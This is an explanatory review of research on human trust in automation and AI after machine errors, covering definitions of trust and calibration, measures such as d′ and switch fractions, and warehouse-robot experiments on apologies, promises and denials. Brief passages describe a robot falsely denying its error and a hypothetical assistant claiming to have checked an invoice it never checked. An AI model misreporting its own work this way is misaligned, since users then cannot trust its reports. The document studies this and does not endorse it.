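# Single-session and longitudinal studies of trust after machine errors

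## What trust, reliance and calibration mean, and how long studies watch them

Researchers who study trust in automation ask why people depend on machines, whether they do so to the right degree, and what changes after a machine makes a mistake. The field began with the operators of industrial plants, aircraft and ships, and it now covers robots, driver-assistance systems, chatbots and software that recommends decisions. Research on trust repair examines what a machine can do after an error to regain a user's trust. Experimenters usually study this in a single session, in which they show a person an error, follow it with an apology or an explanation, and give the person a questionnaire a few minutes later. Outside the laboratory, people use such systems for months or years.

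In an invented example, a bookkeeper starts using an AI assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and enters the amounts in the accounts. On the third day it enters 4,150 euros for an invoice of 1,450. She complains, and the assistant replies with an apology and a promise to take more care. Five minutes later a researcher asks how much she trusts it, and she picks 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Over the next two months the assistant enters another 400 invoices. She checks every entry for the first week, then a few, and by the fifth week almost none. The assistant enters all 320 typed invoices correctly but makes mistakes on 20 of the 80 that suppliers photographed with a phone.

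Her rating of 4 reflects how she felt just after the mistake and the apology, before she could know whether the promise would hold. It doesn't show how long she kept checking, whether she ever worked out that the photographs were the problem, or whether she stopped checking because the assistant had earned her trust or because checking was dull.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is what people do

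Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable if it goes badly. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's output, following its advice or leaving its work unchecked. Lee and See use a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. On this view trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, because workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the system on and confidence in one's own skill also affect it. The bookkeeper might trust the assistant but type a short invoice by hand because that is quicker, or distrust it but accept its entries unchecked at the end of the quarter because she has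 no time. Someone who sees her accept an entry has therefore observed reliance but can only guess whether she trusts the assistant.

Another widely used definition comes from research on trust between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. Lee and See would call this willingness an intention, not an attitude, but both definitions separate trust from action. For Mayer and colleagues, people take a risk only when they act on their willingness. They propose that a person acts when their trust exceeds the risk they see in the situation. So the bookkeeper can let a 40-euro invoice pass and check one for 40,000 euros without any change in trust.

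Some researchers distinguish reliance from compliance, but they define the two differently. In *Missing Pieces*, a study of ride-hailing and delivery drivers, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) draw on a model in which reliance means letting a tool recommend decisions at all and compliance means following its recommendations. Lee and See describe an older distinction for warning systems, in which people comply by acting on an alarm and rely by taking no action while the system signals that all is well. The broad sense of reliance covers all of these behaviors.

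Satisfaction is how pleased a person is with the system or with an exchange, whether or not the output was right. The bookkeeper can like her assistant because it is fast and polite, even if her ledger contains a wrong figure. So a long-time user's satisfaction is weak evidence that they understand the system.

### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues argue that a person's trust in a particular party depends on their general readiness to trust others and on how they perceive that party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that make the party competent in some domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the party seems to want to do good to the person, apart from any profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person finds acceptable. These three can vary separately, so a mentor may be kind but lack the skills to help.

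Ability is easy to apply to machines, but integrity and benevolence are harder because software has no intentions in the ordinary sense. Lee and See use parallel terms that fit machines better. Performance (ability) is what the automation does and how reliably, process (integrity) is how it works and whether its method suits the task, and purpose (benevolence) is why its designers built it. They argue that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may attribute motives to it as it takes on human traits such as speech. An assistant that writes apologies gives people many opportunities to do this. A misread figure looks like a lapse of ability, but if the assistant had reported checking an invoice that it never checked, the user might well see a lapse of integrity.

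In both theories, the basis of trust changes as a person gains experience with the other party, but the theories differ on how. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early on, when a person can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence comes to matter more as the two sides interact. After each risk, the person uses the outcome to update their perceptions of the other side's ability, benevolence and integrity before taking the next one. Mayer and colleagues wrote about people in organisations and warned that their theory might not hold elsewhere. Lee and See doubt that trust in machines passes through fixed stages. A new user has seen little of a system's performance but may well have read a clear statement of its purpose, so trust can depend on purpose at first and on performance later. Researchers cannot distinguish these accounts with a single trust rating,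 because both describe change over time.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a person's trust, or reliance, and how reliable the system is. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. Overtrust leads to misuse, where people depend on the system when they should not, and distrust leads to disuse, where they turn down good help.

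A person's reliance on a system can match its accuracy overall and still leave most errors uncaught. The bookkeeper's assistant gets 380 of 400 invoices right, or 95 per cent. If the bookkeeper checks 20 at random and accepts the other 380, her reliance is also 95 per cent, but she can expect to catch only one of the 20 errors. If she instead checks only the 80 photographed invoices, her reliance falls to 80 per cent, which looks too low for a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, but she catches all 20 errors because they are all in that group.

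Lee and See name three properties of trust that an average hides. Trust has functional specificity when it follows the capability of particular functions or modes instead of the whole system, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability barely changes trust. The corresponding skill in behaviour is discrimination, the ability to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones case by case.

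Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers apply calibration to problems it doesn't suit. Calibration assumes that someone can tell whether an output was correct, and that the standard of correctness doesn't change. In their example, a hiker asks a decision tool for the faster of two paths. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and suffers a head injury. The accuracy of the advice doesn't settle whether the choice was good. The objection doesn't apply to invoices, where the right figure is on the paper, but it does apply to much of what people now ask of AI systems. Long use adds another difficulty, because a system may change its user's preferences or goals, and with them the standard for judging its output, and its maker may replace the underlying model. Calibration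 is easiest to define for tasks with clear, stable answers, which are also the tasks that suit a short experiment.

### Violation and repair

A trust violation is an event, such as an error, that lowers trust in the system. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes a typical laboratory version. A participant and a robot process ten boxes in a virtual warehouse, and each box should carry the serial number shown on a display. The robot commits a violation when it presents a box with the wrong number, and the pair loses time and the chance to earn points. The participant can spot this error immediately by comparing the two numbers. A misread invoice is harder to spot, and an error lowers trust only once someone notices it.

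Lee and See also distinguish acute failures, after which the system returns to its former capability, from chronic failures, such as a software bug, which persist. On the third day the bookkeeper cannot tell which kind she has met, because one wrong figure looks the same either way. She can find out only if she keeps using the assistant and checking its figures.

Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust after a violation. Esterwood lists four common verbal forms, each with a supposed mechanism:

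- An apology expresses regret and works, if it works, by encouraging forgiveness.
- A denial rejects the blame or moves it elsewhere, and depends largely on inaccurate information.
- An explanation gives the reasons for the failure and works by informing.
- A promise commits the system to do better and draws attention away from the past.

According to *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), most studies of trust repair with robots use strategies that people use with one another.

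None of these four messages improves the machine. If the assistant apologises but keeps misreading photographs, and the bookkeeper's rating rises from 4 to 6, the repair has succeeded even though her calibration may well be worse than before. An experimenter who counts a higher rating as success needs another reason to think the system deserved it. When the repair is a promise, that reason can only come from what the system does afterwards.

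### Two meanings of "over time"

Studies of trust "over time" may run many trials within an hour or bring people back over days or months, and both kinds are called "longitudinal". *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) uses the word for ratings across 15 items in one task (XAI is explainable AI, systems that come with an account of their outputs or limits). *Designer Driving*, by Kazi, Stanton and colleagues, uses it for ten days in a driving simulator. Fifteen items are enough to show a rating drifting up or down, but the task is too short to show the effects of forgetting or a busy week, or whether a user gives up on the system. The stricter and more helpful usage reserves "longitudinal" for studies that measure the same people on two or more occasions separated by days or longer.

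By that standard, most studies in the field are short. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, examined the 128 most cited articles on the subject and found that 88 of them measured trust only once. Articles take years to collect citations, so this sample favors older work, and newer studies probably follow trust over time a little more often. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points to a growing body of research on repeated interaction, but it still describes most empirical work on AI-assisted decisions as confined to single sessions, with measurements taken immediately after exposure, so nobody can tell whether the effects persist.

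### Four designs

In a single-session study, each person takes part once, usually for under two hours. The researcher controls the error, the repair and the timing of the questionnaire, and leaves to chance only what participants bring with them, such as their mood and past experience with machines.

A repeated-trial study also fits into one session, but it measures trust or reliance after each of many tasks. The researcher also controls the order of successes and failures, but not the participant's boredom, fatigue or any pattern they think they have spotted.

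In a multi-session experiment, people come back over days or weeks. The researcher still decides when the system fails, but can't control what happens between visits or whether people return. Kazi and colleagues ran such an experiment with fifteen student drivers and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and gap to the car ahead. The system worked on all ten days for one group, on five days in random order for another, and on none for the last, and the researchers collected trust ratings every day. They criticized one-off experiments for giving drivers no chance to recalibrate.

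A field study follows people who use a system in their own work, travel, care or daily life. The researcher may control which version each person gets and when to ask questions, but does not control the errors, the stakes or how much people use the system. Chen and colleagues gave working drivers a tool that recommended hours and estimated earnings. They varied how the tool presented its estimates, but whether an estimate came true depended on demand for rides and deliveries.

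Researchers disagree about how much control a study of trust can give up. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that researchers are not truly measuring trust unless they manipulate how trustworthy the system is, which they cannot do in many field settings. Chen and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that most evaluations use hypothetical or low-stakes tasks without the real uncertainty that makes trust matter. Both complaints seem fair. When trust rises in the field, it can be hard to tell whether the user learned something or the system happened to perform well for a while. In the laboratory, researchers know what caused the rise but have little idea whether it would last. Multi-session experiments partly address both complaints, but the time and money they require tend to keep them small.

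Neither side disputes that trust and reliance reinforce each other. According to Lee and See, people who distrust a system avoid it and learn little about it, while people who trust it watch it less closely, so their trust may keep growing even if it occasionally fails. The evidence therefore needs to show whether months of using a fallible system teach people when to trust it or only make them comfortable enough to stop looking for errors. Trust ratings alone may not show this, because after two months a bookkeeper who checks the photographed invoices and one who checks nothing might both give the assistant a 6.

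## Measures of satisfaction, trust and reliance

Researchers can collect ratings of satisfaction and trust almost anywhere, because they need only a willing respondent. But two bookkeepers who both rate their assistant 6 out of 7 may rely on it differently, and a researcher can tell them apart only by seeing what each one checks and knowing which entries were wrong. Counting accepted and rejected outputs requires a record of behaviour. Measuring calibration and discrimination also requires the right answers, which researchers usually have in a laboratory but often lack elsewhere.

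### Satisfaction and continued use

Satisfaction questionnaires measure whether people find a system pleasant, useful or easy to work with. They suit a company that wants to know whether people will come back, but a fast, polite assistant can score well on them even if it gets figures wrong.

Some features that protect people from errors also make a system less pleasant to use. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they take an AI's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people rated them as less useful than interfaces that let them act quickly. A company that relied on ratings alone would therefore choose the interface that lets more errors through.

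Continued use is a behavioural measure that a company can take from its logs, but people keep using systems for many reasons. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of AI advice, point out that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. People who stop using a system may have noticed its errors or just changed jobs. If dissatisfied users leave first, average satisfaction among those who remain rises from month to month even if no one becomes more satisfied.

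### Trust questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force that became a journal article in 2000. In a related paper, *Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems*, they objected that earlier questionnaires had no empirical basis and did not separate trust from distrust. They used cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping items, to find words that people link with trust in machines. They drew 12 statements from two clusters, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". They treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension.

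The scale has known weaknesses. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University collection of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, note that the developers tested single words but published full statements. The developers did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (2019), Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the scale skews answers toward the positive end.

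The skew may matter little when a researcher compares two groups who fill in the same form, since it should affect both. It matters more when the researcher wants to know whether trust is calibrated to the system's reliability. An average of 5.5 out of 7 might reflect overtrust or the skew, and no point on the scale corresponds to a system that is right 80 per cent of the time.

Researchers also edit the questionnaire. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the same scale, warns that altering a questionnaire's components can easily undo its validation. This is a particular concern in longitudinal studies, where researchers may shorten the questionnaire because people tire of answering 12 questions every week. If they do this partway through, a change in scores may come from the edit rather than from the participants.

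In the 1990s, Muir and Moray asked operators of a simulated plant to rate qualities such as predictability and dependability separately, as well as their overall trust. According to *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), these and similar experiments showed that small errors lower reported trust even when overall performance is unaffected, though less so when people know the system's limits beforehand. Separate ratings can help explain such a drop, because an operator might reasonably find the machine less predictable but just as competent, a difference that a single overall score would not show.

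Newer instruments divide trust in other ways. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of quantitative measures, recommends covering both what people think of a system and how they feel about it. In *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, Akyurt (2026) sorted 263 questionnaire items from 63 recent studies into performance, benevolence, integrity and overall trust. An apology could plausibly raise ratings of benevolence without changing ratings of performance, so whether it appears to repair trust might depend on the questionnaire.

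### Single ratings after each case

Long questionnaires are impractical to repeat after every task, so repeated-trial studies tend to use one or a few quick ratings. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* compared the two approaches. In a session of about 34 minutes, 418 people in the UK looked at 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. After each one, they used three sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. They also completed a 30-item trust questionnaire before the first case and after the last.

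The three sliders gave almost the same information. Trust correlated with trustworthiness at .93 and with estimated accuracy at .87, and trustworthiness correlated with estimated accuracy at .91. People may think of trust in a prediction as a guess about whether it is right, which would make calibration easier to study, or they may drag neighbouring sliders to roughly the same place. The correlations fit both explanations.

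The quick ratings varied more with the system's performance than the questionnaire scores did. The researchers divided the cases into five packages in which the AI made different mistakes. The package a person saw explained 6.4 per cent of the variance in the combined trust sliders, but only 0.2 per cent in the final questionnaire. A general questionnaire may therefore fail to detect a change in performance that case-by-case ratings would show.

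The packages explained much more of the variance in the distance between people's slider ratings and the system's measured performance, about 31 per cent on average. The researchers take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality. But most of the performance benchmarks also differed between packages, so part of this variance would have appeared even if everyone had given the same rating.

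The study found no sign that calibration improved with experience, although the models that would have tested this case by case did not fit reliably. Participants probably could not have improved much, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, which left participants with only the cues on the screen to judge the system by.

### What people say they would do

Some researchers ask about behaviour instead of attitude. Islam and colleagues built CoSLR, a tool that uses language models to plan, search and write up reviews of scientific literature, stopping at fixed points for the user's approval. They had 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, try it for about 15 minutes and then rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. Twenty-two chose 4 or 5, 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 chose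 1 or 2. Participants also gave the tool good usability ratings, and Islam and colleagues conclude that high usability is not evidence that people oversee a system well.

That conclusion seems right, but the study gives it only modest support. The researchers did not observe whether participants checked the summaries or measure how accurate the summaries were, so some of the ratings of 4 and 5 may have been justified. Participants who trusted unchecked output also expected the tool to save more time (a rank correlation of .30), but none of them had completed a review, and the form had no option for saving no time. Islam and colleagues suspect that the time question partly measured a general attitude toward AI. If so, the two answers may be correlated because both reflect that attitude.

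In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the AI's recommendation (a correlation of .425). People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information helped people calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Ratings can give some indication of how a group will behave, but they are a weak basis for predicting what one user will do.

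### Acceptance, switching, overriding and checking

The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that a person accepts. One version is the approval rate for a coding agent. Researchers can calculate it from a log alone. A careful user of an excellent system would have a high acceptance rate, but so would someone who has stopped checking the outputs.

Many experiments therefore use two steps. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out two measures for this design:

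- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the system's advice ÷ all decisions
- Switch fraction = decisions switched to match the advice ÷ decisions on which the person first disagreed with it

The agreement fraction includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the advice. The switch fraction leaves those cases out, so it comes closer to measuring the system's influence. Neither fraction measures whether the person was right to follow the advice.

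Raees and Papangelis found the two-step design in 20 of their 22 studies. Making people commit to an answer before they see the advice is itself a form of cognitive forcing, which reduces over-reliance. These experiments therefore probably understate how much people over-rely on systems in ordinary use, where few users write down their own answer first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this problem in some datasets by comparing people who received advice with a control group who did not. This comparison measures the effect of advice on a group, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

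The override rate is the share of outputs that a person rejects or changes. The checking rate is the share that they inspect, for instance by opening a source or comparing an entry with the invoice. A study that logs only acceptance can't distinguish someone who checks every output and then accepts it from someone who accepts every output without looking. A log of checks can overstate how much people inspect, since they can click through a checkpoint without reading anything. A fall in checking may be sensible if it is confined to easy cases, such as the typed invoices, so researchers need to count checks separately for each kind of case.

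### Formulas that need the right answers

The simplest measure of calibration subtracts the system's accuracy from the person's reliance:

Calibration gap = acceptance rate − system accuracy

A positive gap means the person accepts more than the system's record justifies, and a negative gap means they accept less. The formula needs only an estimate of overall accuracy, which a company can get by auditing a random sample. But the formula can't show whether the person accepts the right outputs, as in the example of the bookkeeper's random checks.

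To measure discrimination, researchers borrow from signal detection theory, which describes how observers tell a signal from noise. *Beyond AI advice* applies it to AI by treating the acceptance of right advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. Let H be the share of right outputs that a person accepts and F the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Two formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, separate the ability to tell outputs apart from the general readiness to say yes:

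- Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0, whatever their acceptance rate. A negative c means the person leans toward accepting.

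In a hypothetical example, an office worker uses software to route 100 letters a week, and it picks the right department for 80 of them. When she rejects its choice, she routes the letter herself and gets it right 70 per cent of the time.

| | Week 1 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 70 | 79 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Acceptance rate | 78% | 97% |
| Acceptance rate minus accuracy | −2 points | +17 points |
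| Discrimination (d′) | 1.40 | 0.96 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.45 | −1.76 |
| Letters correctly routed in the end | 85.4 | 81.1 |

In week 1 the worker looks well calibrated, because her acceptance rate is within two points of the software's accuracy, but she accepts 8 of its 20 errors. By week 8 she accepts 18. She may well be happier with the software by then, since she reroutes 3 letters a week instead of 22. But if she accepted everything, 80 letters would reach the right department, and her reviewing now adds only about one to that total, down from more than five. If her own routing skill also fades, it adds even less.

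The fall in d′ deserves more caution than the rise in missed errors. Had her d′ stayed at 1.40 while she accepted 18 wrong outputs, she would have accepted 79.7 right ones instead of 79, so the whole decline depends on less than one letter. With a single user and 20 errors a week, chance could easily explain a drop in d′ from 1.40 to 0.96, but it could not easily explain a rise from 8 missed errors to 18. She has clearly become more ready to accept outputs, but a researcher would need many more users or tasks to show that she had also become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

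When someone accepts every right output, d′ has no finite value, because z has none at 100 per cent. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count of accepted outputs and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in measuring whether people can spot AI teammates. With it, the worker's d′ falls from 1.37 in week 1 to 0.91 in week 8. If she had accepted all 80 right letters in week 8 instead of 79, her corrected d′ would have been 1.32, almost as high as in week 1. d′ is least stable when people accept nearly everything, as long-term users often do, so studies should report H and F next to it.

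Scores that combine responses to right and wrong advice can also rise without people getting better at telling the two apart. If most advice is right, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise a combined score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

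### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios for the two-step design. Their reason was that overall measures can't show whether a person recognised good advice or merely agreed with it from the start. As *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates them, the ratios are:

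- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was first wrong, the advice was right and the final answer was right ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice was right
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was first right, the advice was wrong and the final answer was right ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the advice was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues used them in an experiment with 200 participants on how explanations affect reliance.

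Suppose the office worker now routes each letter herself before she sees the software's choice, and is right 70 per cent of the time whether or not the software is right. She will be wrong and the software right on 24 letters, and she will be right and the software wrong on 14. If she switches to the right answer on 18 of the 24, her relative AI reliance is 0.75. If she keeps her right answer on 7 of the 14, her relative self-reliance is 0.50. Neither ratio means much alone, because someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores 0 and 1.

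The ratios leave out the other 62 letters. On 56 of these the worker and the software are both right at first, and on 6 they are both wrong. Leaving out the 56 removes the coincidental agreement that worried Schemmer and colleagues. Leaving out the 6 is harder to defend, because an error the person and the system share is the most likely to go unnoticed. Raees and Papangelis describe an alternative by Cabitza and colleagues that names all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, but only 2 of their 22 studies use it. Ten studies report relative AI reliance, nine report relative self-reliance, and sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions. Raees and Papangelis add that few studies examine how reliance develops over time.

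### When the concepts share a measure, or no right answer exists

Benk and Sokol object that researchers define calibration and appropriate reliance differently but measure them in largely the same way. Studies have used the number of times a person follows an AI's predictions as evidence of both, so one paper may report better calibration and another more appropriate reliance after counting the same thing. The formulas above can distinguish the two, since someone who accepts outputs at random can have an ideal calibration gap of zero but also a d′ of zero. But these formulas all measure behaviour. To study whether trust itself is calibrated, researchers have to compare an attitude with a success rate. For example, they can ask people how many of the next 100 outputs they expect to be right and compare the answer directly with the system's accuracy.

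*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. For these questions, researchers can report acceptance, switching and satisfaction, but not calibration.

Even where right answers exist, field researchers may be unable to see them. Using complaints and corrections instead can give badly wrong results. In week 8 the office worker rejected 3 letters out of 100. A company that counted every accepted output as correct would put the software's accuracy at 97 per cent, the same as her acceptance rate, and conclude that she was perfectly calibrated.

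## Single-session experiments on repairing trust

In laboratory experiments on trust repair, researchers decide which of a machine's outputs are wrong, so they can give every participant the same errors and change only the message that follows them. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan have run several such experiments in the virtual warehouse mentioned earlier, where a person and a robot process boxes. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan an online experiment in the same warehouse. They expect a humorous apology to work better than a plain one after a small error but not after a serious one.

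### The box-sorting task

*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) describes the procedure in detail. The robot presents ten boxes to an online participant, who checks each box's serial number and approves or rejects it. Boxes 3, 6 and 9 are wrong, so the robot is right 70 per cent of the time.

Each time the robot picks a wrong box, it says one sentence, which depends on the participant's group. The apology is "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time", and the promise is "I'll do better next time and get the right box". In the denial, the robot insists that it picked correctly and that something else must have gone wrong. Some experiments add an explanation, "I see, that was the wrong serial number", which identifies the error but not its cause. In one comparison group the robot makes the same three errors and stays silent, and in another it makes no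 errors.

Participants fill in a three-item trust questionnaire six times, just before each wrong box and just after the message that follows it. The researchers subtract the first rating in each pair from the second. The session takes 15 to 25 minutes, including training and questionnaires, so the second rating probably comes within a minute or two of the error.

The stakes in these experiments are low. In the 2023 study, participants earned a point for each right box they approved and each wrong box they rejected, so someone who caught all three errors still finished with a perfect score. The top scorers won five dollars, yet trust still fell after the errors.

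### Three errors in ten boxes

One of the warehouse studies had 240 participants. Esterwood reports that after three errors, none of the four strategies had fully repaired people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst. The study became known for the slogan "three strikes and you're out", which Robert used in an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2023).

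Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness only once, after the task was over, so the study can't show whether the messages worked after the first error and stopped working by the third, or never worked at all. *Having the Right Attitude* and the 2023 study avoid this problem by taking ratings around each error. But in both, as *When Robots Say No* (2025) says of Esterwood and Robert's work, the errors may have come too close together for trust to recover in between. Only two correct boxes separate one error from the next, and only one box follows the third error.

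In *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), Esterwood and Robert asked whether trust repair depends on people's prior attitudes toward robots. They assigned 100 people to five groups of 20, one for each of four repair strategies and one with a silent robot. Before the task, participants rated statements, including one about whether they would enjoy working with a robot. The researchers expected every strategy to become less effective as the robot made more errors.

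On average, the choice of message made no statistically reliable difference to trust after any of the three errors. People's prior attitude toward working with robots changed the effect of the message only after the second error, and mostly for promises. Those who liked the idea lost less trust when the robot promised to do better, but among those who disliked it, the promise was possibly the least effective message. Esterwood and Robert suggest that people are still working out how far to trust the robot at the first error, have made up their minds by the second, and start to reconsider at the third.

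The researchers proposed that explanation after seeing the results, and the results are fragile. Each group had only 20 people, and the researchers tested the effect of attitude separately at each of three errors. Only one test was positive, with a p-value of .03, which means that chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about 3 times in 100. Because they ran three tests, that result is weak support for a theory about second errors, though an overall test across the three errors pointed the same way. The researchers also replaced every rise in trust with zero before the analysis, so they could detect whether a message limited the loss of trust, but not whether it left trust higher than before.

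The 2023 study used 80 people per group, so it is a partial check on this result, although it did not measure attitudes toward working with robots or test explanations. Among the 320 participants who saw errors, Esterwood and Robert found no sign that the strategies' effects differed from one error to the next. The second error may therefore have stood out only because the other study had a smaller sample.

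The larger study found a different reason why an apology may work on one person and fail on another. Before the main task, participants rated how capable they thought the robot was of experiences such as emotions. For each extra point on that scale, trust after an error held up better by 0.44 points in the apology group, 0.32 in the denial group and 0.15 in the silent group, whose robot said nothing. The promise group showed no such trend. Esterwood and Robert conclude that apologies and denials both work better on people who credit a robot with feelings, but the evidence supports this only for apologies, because the denial trend was not reliably steeper than the silent group's.

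### Errors and deliberate choices

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared a partner that fails to notice a danger with one that knowingly takes a risk, whereas every violation in the warehouse experiment was a lapse of ability. Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, each went on two simulated military missions of about 12 minutes. A virtual partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, led the way and was supposed to detect explosives. Partway through, an explosion went off a few metres ahead, harmless but meant to startle.

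In one mission, the partner then admitted that it had advised the student badly because its sensor was too weak. In the other, it said that it had chosen the fastest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time. About half the students heard the first explanation in their first mission, and the rest heard it in their second. Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 after an early success, right after the explosion and again after the explanation. By the last rating, they had followed one more instruction but did not yet know whether it was sound.

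| Average rating, 1 to 5 | After early success | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Sensor error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Sensor error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Deliberate choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Deliberate choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Deliberate choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner blamed its sensor, ratings of its benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, while ability ratings recovered less than half of their loss. When the partner said it had chosen the risk, only ability ratings rose reliably. Integrity ratings barely changed, and benevolence ratings fell further. The pattern was the same for human and robot partners, but the two differed little, since both were animated figures that gave orders and that participants could not answer.

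Kox and colleagues expected the sensor explanation to keep ability ratings low, since it amounts to admitting that the equipment is inadequate. They offer two reasons why it did not. The partner said "I failed to advise you correctly", which is close to an apology and may have made it seem self-aware. Some students also blamed only the sensor, not the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

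No student had a partner who gave no explanation. Ability ratings rose after both explanations, by 0.6 and 0.4 points, but some of that rise might have happened without an explanation, as the shock wore off and the mission went on without another explosion. The gap in benevolence ratings is much harder to dismiss, because the same students rated both partners and ended at 3.8 for one and 2.7 for the other. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a chosen risk damages trust in a way that an error does not, and weaker evidence that either explanation repaired trust.

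### The average effect is small

Early studies disagreed about whether robots' apologies repair trust. Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they did not, and one in which they made people think less of the robot's performance. Of the five studies of explanations, one found that they worked, three that they didn't, and one had mixed results. A separate review by the same two researchers, cited in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023), found no consistency in the effects of repair.

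Counting studies this way treats a study that was too small to detect an effect as evidence against one. Esterwood and Robert later improved on this with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It covered 22 experiments on robots, with 3,763 participants in all, and included only experiments with a no-repair condition, so the Kox study would not have qualified. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that repair had a statistically significant but small overall effect, and that apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

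By a common rule of thumb, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the Kox study, trust ratings taken right after the explosion had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so a small effect would be about 0.2 points. The explosion had lowered trust in the partner by 1.1 points. This is an illustration on another study's scale, not the meta-analysis's estimate, but it shows how a repair can have a real effect and still leave most of the lost trust unrestored.

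The small average effect might hide larger effects that cancel out. If promises help people who like robots and put off people who don't, the average will be near zero. A designer could use this only if they knew in advance which kind of person was listening. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a study of apology, denial and compensation, likewise found that people generally inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies.

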